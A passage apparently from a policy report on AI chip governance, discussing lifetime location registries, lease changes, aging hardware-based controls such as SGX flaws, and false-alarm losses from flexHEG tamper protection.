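CSET recommends making one body responsible for each chip's intended location for as long as the chip exists, even as its owners change. That body could be the Bureau of Industry and Security, the chip's designer or a trusted third party. This is better than relying on each seller to pass on the duty, because the record could be lost at any sale. To enforce this, governments could refuse software updates and repairs to any chip whose new owner hadn't registered it. That penalty would matter less to owners of old chips that no longer get updates.

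A registry of owners can also miss a change of user. When Anthropic gave up its lease on SpaceX's H200s, for example, SpaceX still owned the chips and could lease them to another customer. Regulators who care about what people do with the chips also need the cloud company's customer records.

### When the controls themselves grow old

Long chip lives are a problem for built-in controls because a flaw in the circuits, unlike one in software, can't be fixed with an update and lasts as long as the hardware. Ansari describes how researchers have repeatedly found flaws in SGX, Intel's protected area for sensitive code, and notes that some hardware can't switch to a new form of encryption when the old one becomes unsafe.

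Rapid turnover would help built-in controls, since each new generation of chips could fix flaws in the last. A cap that slowed turnover would leave inspectors relying on old controls just when cheating became more valuable. The cap could include an exception that lets owners exchange chips with broken controls early for secure chips with the same total speed.

Tamper protection may also raise the failure rate. Some flexHEG designs would permanently disable a chip that detected an intrusion, so a false alarm would destroy a working chip. If false alarms disabled 0.5% of chips a year, total annual losses would rise from 2% to 2.5%. The registry would need a separate category for these chips, because inspectors would want to examine each one before approving a replacement.
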